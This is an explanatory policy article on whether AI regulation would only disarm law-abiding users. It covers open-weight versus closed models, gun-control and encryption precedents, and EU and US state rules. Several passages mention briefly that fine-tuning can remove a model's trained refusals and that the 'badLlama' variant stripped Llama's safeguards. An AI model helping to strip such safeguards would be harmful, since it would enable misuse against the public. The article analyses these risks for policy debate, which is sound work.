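# "If we regulate AI, only the bad guys will have AI": the argument and its assumptions about open and closed models

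## What does the argument say, and what are open and closed models?

"If we regulate AI, only the bad guys will have AI" is an objection to government rules on artificial intelligence. People who raise it argue that criminals and hostile states would ignore the rules and keep using capable AI, while responsible people would obey them and lose access to it.

The slogan "If we regulate AI, only the bad guys will have AI" borrows its phrasing from American opponents of gun control. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post of August 2026, gives the version that defenders of freely downloadable AI now use: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The post appeared during a dispute about Chinese models. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 and put it online for anyone to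 download eleven days later. Around the same time, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using such Chinese models. The AI reporter Tony Peng put the argument concisely when he objected that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", because bad actors abroad would still download the models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes Peng's remark in order to dispute it.

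### One argument, two conclusions

People often draw two conclusions from this reasoning together, though neither requires the other. One is that governments should not regulate AI. The other is that developers should publish their capable models, so that law-abiding people have whatever criminals have.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accepts part of the reasoning but still wants regulation. In a statement that Anthropic published in late July 2026, Amodei takes a position close to Peng's on the proposed ban, arguing that stopping US businesses from using downloadable models does nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Yet Amodei wants governments to require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether or not the developer plans to publish it. MacCarthy, who teaches technology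 policy at Georgetown University, takes a similar position. He calls a ban on all open models a terrible idea, but argues that the law should require their developers to reduce risks like any other developer, and should keep models that fail their assessments off the market.

Some companies that support publishing models also support some rules. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many other companies signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They oppose any ban on publishing models, but they ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and for targeted legal measures against companies that unlawfully extract value from other firms' models.

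A company can just as well oppose regulation and still keep its best model to itself for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Google, which sell their leading models as closed products, both signed the July letter, though not until days after it came out, as Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Their signatures support the freedom to publish models without committing either company to publish its own.

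Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes a version of the argument about hacking. Saxe argues that attackers already have capable models, so restrictions mostly hurt the people defending networks. Saxe wants developers to publish more models, but also wants companies to offer their strongest cybersecurity capabilities widely through models they continue to host and monitor. This second proposal would give more people access to those capabilities without requiring companies to publish the models.

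### What weights are

A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and the final weights hold whatever the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to release advanced models, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input.

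An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Someone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the company that made it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, notes that they can also study, modify and share the weights, and use them on a private computer or a rented cloud account. People who run the model on their own machine can keep sensitive data there. Well before the current dispute, the fast.ai essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that anyone with the full version of a powerful model can do far more than someone who reaches it through a restricted service.

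*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that a model's weights are enough to run and adjust it, but not to rebuild it. Retraining a model from the beginning or changing its basic design requires the training data and code, which most developers who publish weights keep back. The paper compares a model to a cake, whose ingredients and baking method nobody can reliably work out from the finished product. It argues that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have built Llama 3 from the published weights of Meta's Llama 2 model.

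This is why "open source", the term most people use, is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few limits on users. Llama came with neither the training data nor an unrestricted licence. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 exclude companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibit certain uses. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that science and society need fully open models.

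### The range of access

There are several levels of openness between a model that only its maker can access and one that anybody can rebuild. The table follows the levels that Bengio and colleagues set out and adds trusted access, which means giving a capable model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted users. Safeguards here are measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on requests, monitoring and account bans.

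| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example | Controls the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | All |
| Trusted access | Apply, pass vetting, then use the model | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Choice of users, monitoring, bans, updates, withdrawal; looser filters |
| Public app | Use the model inside one product | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) | Monitoring, filters, bans, updates, withdrawal |
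| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | The same as for an app |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Train a custom version on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The same, plus a veto over training data |
| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and copy the model anywhere | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek), Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Licence terms |
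| Weights, code and data | Also retrain or redesign it | BLOOM (BigScience) | Licence terms, if any |

The two Claude entries show how much of this depends on a model's safeguards and access rules. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

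A company that hosts its own model can also change the service after release. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that an earlier version, Fable 5, returned from an export ban in July 2026 with the same weights, but with a classifier (a program that sorts requests) passing the hardest tasks to a different model. Every user got the change at once, whether they wanted it or not.

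None of that is possible below the line in the table where downloads begin. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats this as the critical boundary. Above it, developers can update their filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the system down. Once they publish the weights, they lose the following:

- Monitoring. The developer cannot see who runs a downloaded copy or what they ask of it.
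- Filters. Those on the developer's servers do not touch a copy running elsewhere. Refusals that the developer trained into the model do come with the file, but whoever holds the file can try to train them out again.
- Bans. A person running a private copy has no account to close.
- Updates. The developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.
- Withdrawal. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which puts off casual users. Copies on private disks stay where they are.

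After a developer publishes a model, the licence gives it a legal claim against people who break the terms but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Nobel and colleagues mention "badLlama", a variant of Llama whose makers removed all its safeguards, plausibly in breach of Meta's licence.

Few people in the dispute deny that this control is lost permanently. The signatories of the July letter concede that published weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei, on the other side, makes the same point, as does Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. They disagree about how much this matters, given that users gain wider access, more freedom to customise, and a model that runs on their own machines. Since nobody can undo a release, the developer has to judge it beforehand.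 One common measure is *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other technology.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and compute

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of examples. It changes the weights only a little but can change the model's behaviour a lot. Nobel and colleagues imagine engineers retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. The same technique can teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests. A company can reject training material that users submit through its fine-tuning interface, but nobody can do this when users have the weights themselves.

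Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, normally a stronger one. Developers send the stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. They don't need the stronger model's weights, so they can distill closed models too. The July letter's signatories defend distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, since distilling a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch and so helps Chinese companies approach the *frontier*, the most capable models at a given time. Distillation therefore affects the *open-closed gap*, which is the time between a closed model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it.

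Compute is the chips and computing time that a model needs. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of it, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs much less, but someone who downloads one for free still needs hardware, or the money to rent it. Governments can control chips more easily than weights, because chips have to be manufactured and shipped, while a file of weights can cross a border in seconds. Amodei's first recommendation is therefore to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

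### Who the "bad guys" are

The slogan leaves its villains unnamed, and people who use it have at least three kinds in mind.

The most obvious "bad guys" are criminals and terrorists, who might use a model to break into computer networks, run frauds or get help with a biological weapon. They most closely match the outlaws in the original gun-control slogan because they are subject to a country's laws and break them.

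Rival states are in a different position, because another country's AI rules never applied to them. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute lists them alongside criminals and terrorists in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, but Amodei rightly treats states separately. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. That fear doesn't depend on whether anyone can download the models. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that its makers train in secret and give only to China's army and security ministry. A criminal gang is unlikely to train its own frontier model and has to get one from someone else, so a developer's decision to publish a model matters far more for gangs than for states.

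For others, the bad guys are a government or a handful of companies at home that would control the best AI and decide what everyone else may use. This worry runs through the 2023 fast.ai essay, which objects that very few people will have the full version of a powerful model. The July letter's signatories warn against leaving critical technology in the hands of a few providers, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for a "balance of power" through wide access. Astral Codex Ten, neutral on the policy, describes the stakes as a choice between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". People who fear this third group think a law that reserves the strongest models for a few approved companies would put the bad guys in charge, which is worse than merely failing to disarm them.

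## What must be true for the argument to hold?

The reasoning behind the slogan dates back to at least 1764, when the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria objected in *Of Crimes and Punishments* to laws against carrying weapons because they disarm only people who had no crime in mind. He argued that someone willing to break the gravest laws is unlikely to obey a lesser one that is easy to break. He also thought such laws encourage murder, because attacking an unarmed person takes less courage. Monticello's *Laws that forbid the carrying of arms* explains that people sometimes credit the passage to Thomas Jefferson, who copied it into a notebook of legal extracts.

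### From gun control to encryption

The wording on the bumper stickers is much more recent. In *Slogan*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2013) traced it to a small New York newspaper of 21 December 1967, where a columnist for sportsmen mentioned a caller who wanted to know where to buy the sticker. Popik, in *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns*, collects several uses from the following year. One is a poster against compulsory gun registration in New York State that read "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns". Registration doesn't outlaw guns, so people were already using the slogan against rules well short of a ban. Jonathan Lighter (2013), another subscriber to the list, remembers in *Slogan* that the phrase became popular after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy in 1968,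 when campaigners tried to stop the sale of cheap handguns.

The programmer Phil Zimmermann later adapted the slogan to encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. A 1991 US Senate bill included a non-binding clause asking communications companies to ensure that the government could read their customers' messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann responded by putting his email encryption program, PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), on the internet for free. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, a 1991 essay that he updated in 1999, he wrote, "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." He also complained that American restrictions on encryption had weakened American companies' defences against foreign spies and organised crime. People now make a very similar argument about AI and network defenders.

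The US government investigated Zimmermann for breaking arms-export law. It dropped the case in early 1996, and its export restrictions on strong encryption collapsed in 2000, according to Zimmermann's *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021). Supporters of open-weight models like this precedent because the people who published the software won. The gun-rights newsletter *OSD 384* (Open Source Defense, July 2026) argues that the constitutional right to bear arms is the best framework for thinking about AI, because that right rests on the idea that dangerous technology should be in many hands.

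### Is a model more like a gun or like encryption?

The answer differs between open-weight and closed models, and between making a model and copying one.

| | Guns | Encryption software | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Someone has to manufacture each gun | Nearly free | Nearly free | Outsiders have no file to copy, but can distill the model |
| Cost of making the original | Within reach of many firms | Within reach of one programmer | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars |
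| Cost to the user | The price of a gun | Almost nothing | Hardware, or the rent for it | A subscription or a fee per request |
| Defensive use | Threatening or shooting an attacker | Keeping messages unreadable | Finding flaws, fixing them, spotting attacks | The same, within limits that the developer sets |
| Recall | Police can seize guns one at a time | Impossible | Impossible | The developer can switch it off |

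Published weights clearly resemble encryption in how easily they can be copied. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that export controls work best on physical goods that governments can identify and isolate. A quantum computer, for example, needs bulky refrigeration equipment that officials can trace, and Stout considers weights far harder to control. Zimmermann compares encryption to toothpaste that nobody can put back in the tube, and the comparison applies equally well to a published model.

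The encryption precedent is weakest on the cost of making the original. Zimmermann published PGP's source code along with the program, and a retired official of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, told him in 2004 that this had particularly worried the agency, because the code would show many people how to write their own strong encryption. A model's weights don't show people how to make another model. An essay in Lawfare about whether free-speech law protects weights points out that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve only as instructions to a machine. As Nobel and colleagues found, someone who holds the weights can adjust the model but can't rebuild it. Any competent programmer who had studied PGP could write a successor, but only the few organisations that can afford to train a frontier model can produce its successor.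 Governments can therefore apply rules to those organisations before release, an opportunity they never had with encryption.

Whether wide access to AI would help defenders is harder to settle. Encryption protects the people who use it even when their enemies have it too. A gun doesn't stop a bullet, so its value in defence depends on who shoots first and how well. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg treats AI more like encryption. He writes that if only one person had superhuman hacking ability, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, every system would become harder to break into. David Wroe, in Open Forum, treats AI more like guns and compares Zuckerberg's proposal to handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. Wroe adds that strategists built careers on keeping the peace between two nuclear powers, and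 that nobody has shown that billions of players would reach a balance, or how much damage they would do first. Both men offer thought experiments, and neither measures how quickly defenders can fix the weaknesses attackers find, which the outcome depends on.

Closed models differ from guns and encryption software because their developers can cut off every user at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). No government could have had PGP or Kimi K3 switched off for everyone once people had downloaded them.

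### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Malicious actors ignore rules on AI.
2. They can get capable models anyway.
3. The rules take capability away from people who obey them.
4. Those people need that capability to defend themselves.
5. The danger lies in the intentions of whoever holds a model, and not in the model.
6. What law-abiding people lose through the rules exceeds what anyone gains.

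Therefore governments should not impose the rules.

The sixth premise supports the conclusion almost by itself, and the other five are mainly reasons to believe the sixth. How strongly they support it depends on how strictly one reads the second premise. If every malicious actor could get a model as good as those the rules cover, the rules would prevent no deliberate misuse. If deliberate misuse were also the only danger, even a small loss to everyone else would be reason enough to drop the rules. The word "only" in the slogan suggests this extreme case. If the rules do keep such models from some malicious actors, one has to estimate both that gain and the loss to everyone else, and compare them.

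The second premise doesn't follow from the first, though people often assume it does, because someone willing to break a law may still be unable to get what it restricts. Many proposed AI rules bind developers, who are mostly companies with offices, bank accounts and lawyers. A gang that ignores every law still depends on one of these developers to publish a model, sell access to it or fail to protect it.

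No such rule binds a rival state. Many people in Washington believe China will not regulate its own AI industry, and conclude that domestic regulation would amount to unilateral disarmament. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already regulates it. Chinese law requires a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator before any public-facing AI service launches, and more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese companies develop AI without rules, but the filing rules cover services for the public, so they don't address Amodei's fear of a model built in secret for China's army.

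The third premise depends on which rules people have in mind. In 1985 The Christian Science Monitor's *If this bumper sticker were outlawed, would only outlaws own it?* complained that the gun slogan misleads because most campaigners wanted registration, not prohibition. MacCarthy's case in Tech Policy Press for regulating open models without banning them rests on the same distinction. Gun-rights writers reply that the distinction doesn't last. Bearing Arms' *"If guns are outlawed..." remark hardly a fallacy* argues that every restriction leads to another, until owning a gun is so difficult that guns might as well be illegal. People who worry about AI regulation can cite the June directive as a real example. On paper it required a licence for foreigners, but in practice it also took Fable away from Americans, for 20 days by Open Source Defense's count.

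The Christian Science Monitor also objected to the word "only", because police would still have guns in a country that outlawed them. Zuckerberg makes a similar point about AI, although he is arguing for wide access. He says law enforcement and the military will have more compute than criminals, so they will get more out of the same models, and they will sometimes have better models too. If so, restricting public access would not leave capable AI solely to outlaws. But it could still leave small organisations exposed, and Zuckerberg supports wide access because he thinks official defenders can't secure every small system themselves. People who see the authorities as the "bad guys" would also still have reason to worry.

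On the fourth premise, the July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. A hospital could meet that need with a closed model if the developer allows security work. Nvidia goes further in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), arguing that defenders must be able to inspect advanced AI, adapt it and run it on their own infrastructure. Stout adds that nobody is going to protect billions of devices with a subscription that costs $200 a month. These arguments for publishing weights need separate support, because showing that defenders need AI doesn't show that they need their own copy.

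The fifth premise has its own slogan, "Guns don't kill people—people kill people". A July 1968 advertisement in Popik's collection printed it directly above the line about outlaws. A capable model can increase the damage that a person with bad intentions can do, even though it isn't used for crime on a law-abiding person's laptop. Wroe notes that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his strategy of balancing power through wide access. Making that exception means accepting that access to some capabilities matters, whatever most people intend. The premise also doesn't cover accidents by careful developers, in which nobody intends harm.

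The losses in the sixth premise go beyond weaker defences. Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that limits on American open models would hurt education, competition and innovation, and would push other countries towards Chinese models. These are real losses, and a fair comparison has to count them. But Lambert and Xu don't estimate their size or compare them with an estimate of the misuse that limits might prevent.

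### Would the same reasoning defeat every law?

Opponents of the gun slogan have long replied with parodies. The Christian Science Monitor's was "If murder is outlawed, only outlaws will be murderers", which is true but no reason to legalise murder. The linguist Laurence Horn (2013), in *Slogan*, recalls similar jokes about car theft. Their serious point is that criminals break every law, so if disobedience were a reason not to pass a law, no country could have laws. An article on IVN, a political news site, says that we don't ask criminals whether they want to obey a law before we pass it.

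This refutes anyone who relies on the first premise alone, but few careful defenders of the slogan do. Bearing Arms answers that the slogan is about disadvantage. Gun laws restrain people who obey them and leave criminals free, so the law-abiding are worse off when the two meet. A law against murder doesn't disadvantage decent people, because it forbids only the harm and nothing they wanted to do. Beccaria had already made the general point that banning a tool also forbids every good use of it, comparing weapons laws to taking away fire because people get burnt and water because people drown.

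The reply is right that AI rules differ from laws against murder. Fraud and computer intrusion are already crimes, and keeping them illegal doesn't burden honest people, whereas a ban on capable models would stop honest people from using them to write software, do research and protect networks. But this shows only that rules on tools impose a burden, which can be justified. Most countries require a licence to drive and restrict who can buy explosives. They accept the inconvenience because such rules can make a harmful act harder to attempt, while a law against the act usually takes effect after someone has done it.

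Beccaria's distinction also matters less as a rule gets further from a ban. If a developer has to test a model before release and the model passes, the public waits longer and the developer loses some money, but people still get to use the model. The comparison with taking away fire fits a ban on publication much better than a testing requirement.

### Rules that work without full compliance

Beccaria asked whether people who commit the worst crimes would respect a minor law. Even if they wouldn't, the law may still work if their suppliers obey it. Brewminate (2026) argues this about background checks on gun buyers, since many sellers will refuse to break the law even when the buyer has no scruples. It adds that some violence happens in a rage, when a few days' delay can matter, and that some criminals aren't clever enough to get around the rules.

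The point about suppliers applies better to AI than to guns, because so few organisations can train a frontier model. If all of them keep a capability behind monitored access, a criminal has to deceive one of them, steal the weights or wait until the capability is available elsewhere. The point about rage applies less well, since few people attempt a network intrusion or a biological attack on impulse. Limited skill is an obstacle for some attackers, but it protects the public less as models do more of the technical work.

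Even a rule that determined people eventually defeat can help, since it makes them spend money or wait. Stout, who opposes controls on open models, accepts that export controls can "buy time", and says that their value depends on how a country uses that time. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, giving only vetted defenders access for six months could allow time to repair those flaws, but the delay is worth little if nobody does so.

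Controls can also encourage people to find substitutes. Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of a 2007 US export rule aimed at China. The study found that imports of the restricted goods fell at first, but that the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Any benefit from the delay has to be weighed against that response.

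### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Total harm is the number of attackers who have a capable model times the average harm each one does. Without a rule, there are 800 such attackers, and each does one unit of harm. A rule takes the model away from some of them, but also from some defenders, so each attacker who still has it does 1.5 units of harm.

| Situation | Equipped attackers | Harm per attacker | Total harm |
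|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Most attackers lose the model | 300 | 1.5 | 450 |
| Break-even | about 533 | 1.5 | 800 |
| Most attackers keep the model | 700 | 1.5 | 1,050 |

The same rule, with the same effect on defenders, almost halves the harm in one case and raises it by nearly a third in another. Total harm is unchanged if 800 ÷ 1.5, or about 533, attackers keep the model, so the rule reduces harm only if it takes the model away from more than a third of the 800. More generally, a rule that raises harm per attacker by a fraction *r* reduces total harm only if it takes the model away from more than *r* / (1 + *r*) of the attackers who have it. That threshold is one in eleven for a rule that raises harm per attacker by 10 per cent, and half for a rule that doubles it.

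Total harm depends on which attackers a rule stops as well as how many, and averages can hide a case that favours the slogan. Suppose that 300 of the 800 attackers are experts who do 2 units of harm each, and the other 500 are amateurs who do 0.4 each. The total is still 800. If the rule stops all the amateurs and none of the experts, the number of equipped attackers falls to 300, which looked like a great success in the table. But each expert now does 3 units of harm, so the total rises to 900.

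To apply this to a real rule, someone would need estimates of four quantities:

- How many malicious actors would use a capable model if there were no rule. Developers' reports on the accounts they ban give some indication, but they miss people who run private copies.
- How many would still have one under the rule. This depends on whether an open-weight model of similar ability already exists, how long the open-closed gap is, and how easily attackers can run or steal a model.
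- How much harm the model adds per attacker. The right figure is the marginal one, because people committed fraud and broke into networks before they had AI.
- How much more harm each attacker does when defenders have less access. Researchers could measure how much longer defenders take to find and repair flaws without the model. Trusted access could keep this increase small.

The answers depend on the danger. A small business might well use a model to find holes in its own network, so a rule that takes the model away could noticeably raise the harm from hacking. But hardly anyone uses a chatbot's instructions for making a biological weapon to protect a household from one. A rule that removes only that kind of help takes very little away from defenders, so it could be worthwhile even if it stops only a few attackers.

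The formula covers only deliberate attacks by people who have the model. A full comparison would also include the losses to education, science and competition that worry Lambert and Xu, the accidents that a rule might prevent, and attacks by people who never had a capable model but would benefit from weaker defences.

### Does publishing models make the argument true?

Malicious actors' access to capable models depends partly on what developers have already published. A company that publishes a model because criminals "can get one anyway" may be helping to make that true. The reasoning is sound for one company when thousands of people already have an equally capable model on their own computers, because the company's release then adds little. It is circular as a justification for a policy covering every developer, because that policy partly determines what criminals can get.

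American export rules once had a similar circularity. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, it excluded any model whose weights were public. A developer could therefore exempt a model from the controls by publishing its weights, which would also make them available to the people the controls were meant to stop.

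Restrictions can also help make the second premise true. Stout quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, as calling China's open-weight strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see the same effect in June 2026. The day after the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser deny that the timing was a coincidence. They may be right about the timing and the advertising, but a leading model takes much longer than a day to train, so the directive can't be why Z.ai built GLM-5.2.

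Much therefore depends on whether a comparable model is already public when a government decides on a rule. If it is, the second premise is true for that level of capability, and the government can't reverse that. If only a few closed developers have reached the capability, what they do next and the rules they work under will help determine whether criminals get it. One country can't determine this alone if a developer elsewhere is close behind and plans to publish its model.

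Zimmermann used this circularity on purpose, reasoning that the more people used strong encryption while it was legal, the harder it would be for the government to ban. In 2026 a reader commenting on Open Source Defense's newsletter wrote that encryption's supporters had won more by being "impossible to stop" than by any legal argument, and that avoiding AI regulation would require the same. Someone who publishes a model for that reason is trying to make the second premise true, and has to accept that criminals will get copies too.

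## What do AI rules take from people who obey them?

Some AI rules require a company to file a few reports, while others take a model away from everyone who was using it. So the claim that rules disarm law-abiding people can be right about one law and wrong about another. The table sorts rules by what people must do or give up to comply.

| Kind of rule | Cost to a law-abiding developer | Cost to a law-abiding user | Example |
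|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Staff time, fees, some secrecy | None directly | California's SB 53 |
| Testing before release | Money and delay | A wait | EU duties for the largest models |
| Limits on publishing weights | The freedom to publish | Private copies and the ability to alter them | None in the EU, California or New York |
| Limits on who may use a model | Customers, sometimes staff | The whole model, for anyone excluded | US order of June 2026 on two Claude models |
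| Outright bans | The product | The product | EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |

Only the last row matches the slogan's word "outlawed", and its bans are narrow. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists bans on systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or score them unfairly. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images joined the list on 2 December 2026. These bans cover harmful practices and leave general-purpose models legal, however capable they are, so a hospital or a software firm loses nothing it would have used for defence.

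### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and those duties get heavier as the computing used in training rises. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25, a hundred times as many, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do damage on a large scale.

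Every provider of a general-purpose model has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most also have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from those last three duties. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that published weights and documentation already make a model fairly transparent but reveal little about its training data, so the duties on copyright and training data remain.

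The exemption doesn't cover every model that is called open. The licence has to let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a licence fails if it allows only research use, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 would fail for the second reason, because it has a cap on monthly users.

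The exemption also doesn't cover systemic-risk models, which are the subject of most of the dispute over open weights. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of these models have to evaluate them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, though they can argue that it lacks the capabilities the law is meant to address.

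People who adapt someone else's model usually have no extra obligations. The Commission regards them as providers only if their modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that means over 3 × 10^24 operations, far more than a university or a small company uses for fine-tuning.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and fine a provider €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

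The rules also cover foreign developers, and offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. A Chinese company that publishes weights for Europeans to download therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI. But the Commission would have more trouble collecting a fine from a company with no business in Europe, and no corrective order can change copies that people have already downloaded. These limits on enforcement mean the law puts more pressure on developers that have European customers to lose.

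A European user loses access to a model only if its developer decides that compliance isn't worth the effort, or if the Commission orders a change. Otherwise, the main drawback for users is the wait while the developer finishes its evaluations.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It relies mainly on disclosure. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The law also protects employees who report dangers. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

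New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, compares the two:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
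| Filing and fees | None | A disclosure statement, and a share of the cost of running the scheme |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws set their thresholds by computing power and revenue, so a company can't avoid them by publishing its weights. A start-up that fine-tunes a small model has no duties under either law.

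The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as large, whereas the EU can fine companies 3 per cent of their revenue. New York's legislature originally set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them by 90 per cent to bring the state closer to California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

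New York's definition of catastrophic risk also uses a version of marginal risk, because it excludes the risk that a model will repeat information people can find elsewhere. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

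Neither law stops anyone from using a model. A developer has to pay for compliance staff, disclose some information it would otherwise keep secret, and risk a fine if it breaks its own published framework. The slogan is therefore a very weak argument against rules of this kind. Someone could still make the separate objections that the rules achieve nothing or that many such laws together would be a burden.

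The second complaint has support in Washington. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under the Senate draft, a large developer would face a possible federal veto over its models instead of a reporting duty.

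### Why open-source developers feared SB 1047

Much of open-source developers' suspicion of AI rules goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter forerunner of SB 53.

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut them down and to take reasonable care that neither the models nor versions derived from them enabled mass casualties or comparable harm. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning responsible for the result. Developers who published weights were still worried, because a stranger could remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10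 million and the original developer might be held responsible for the resulting harm. These developers couldn't monitor and ban users as closed developers can, so they would have to rely on a court finding that they had been careful enough beforehand.

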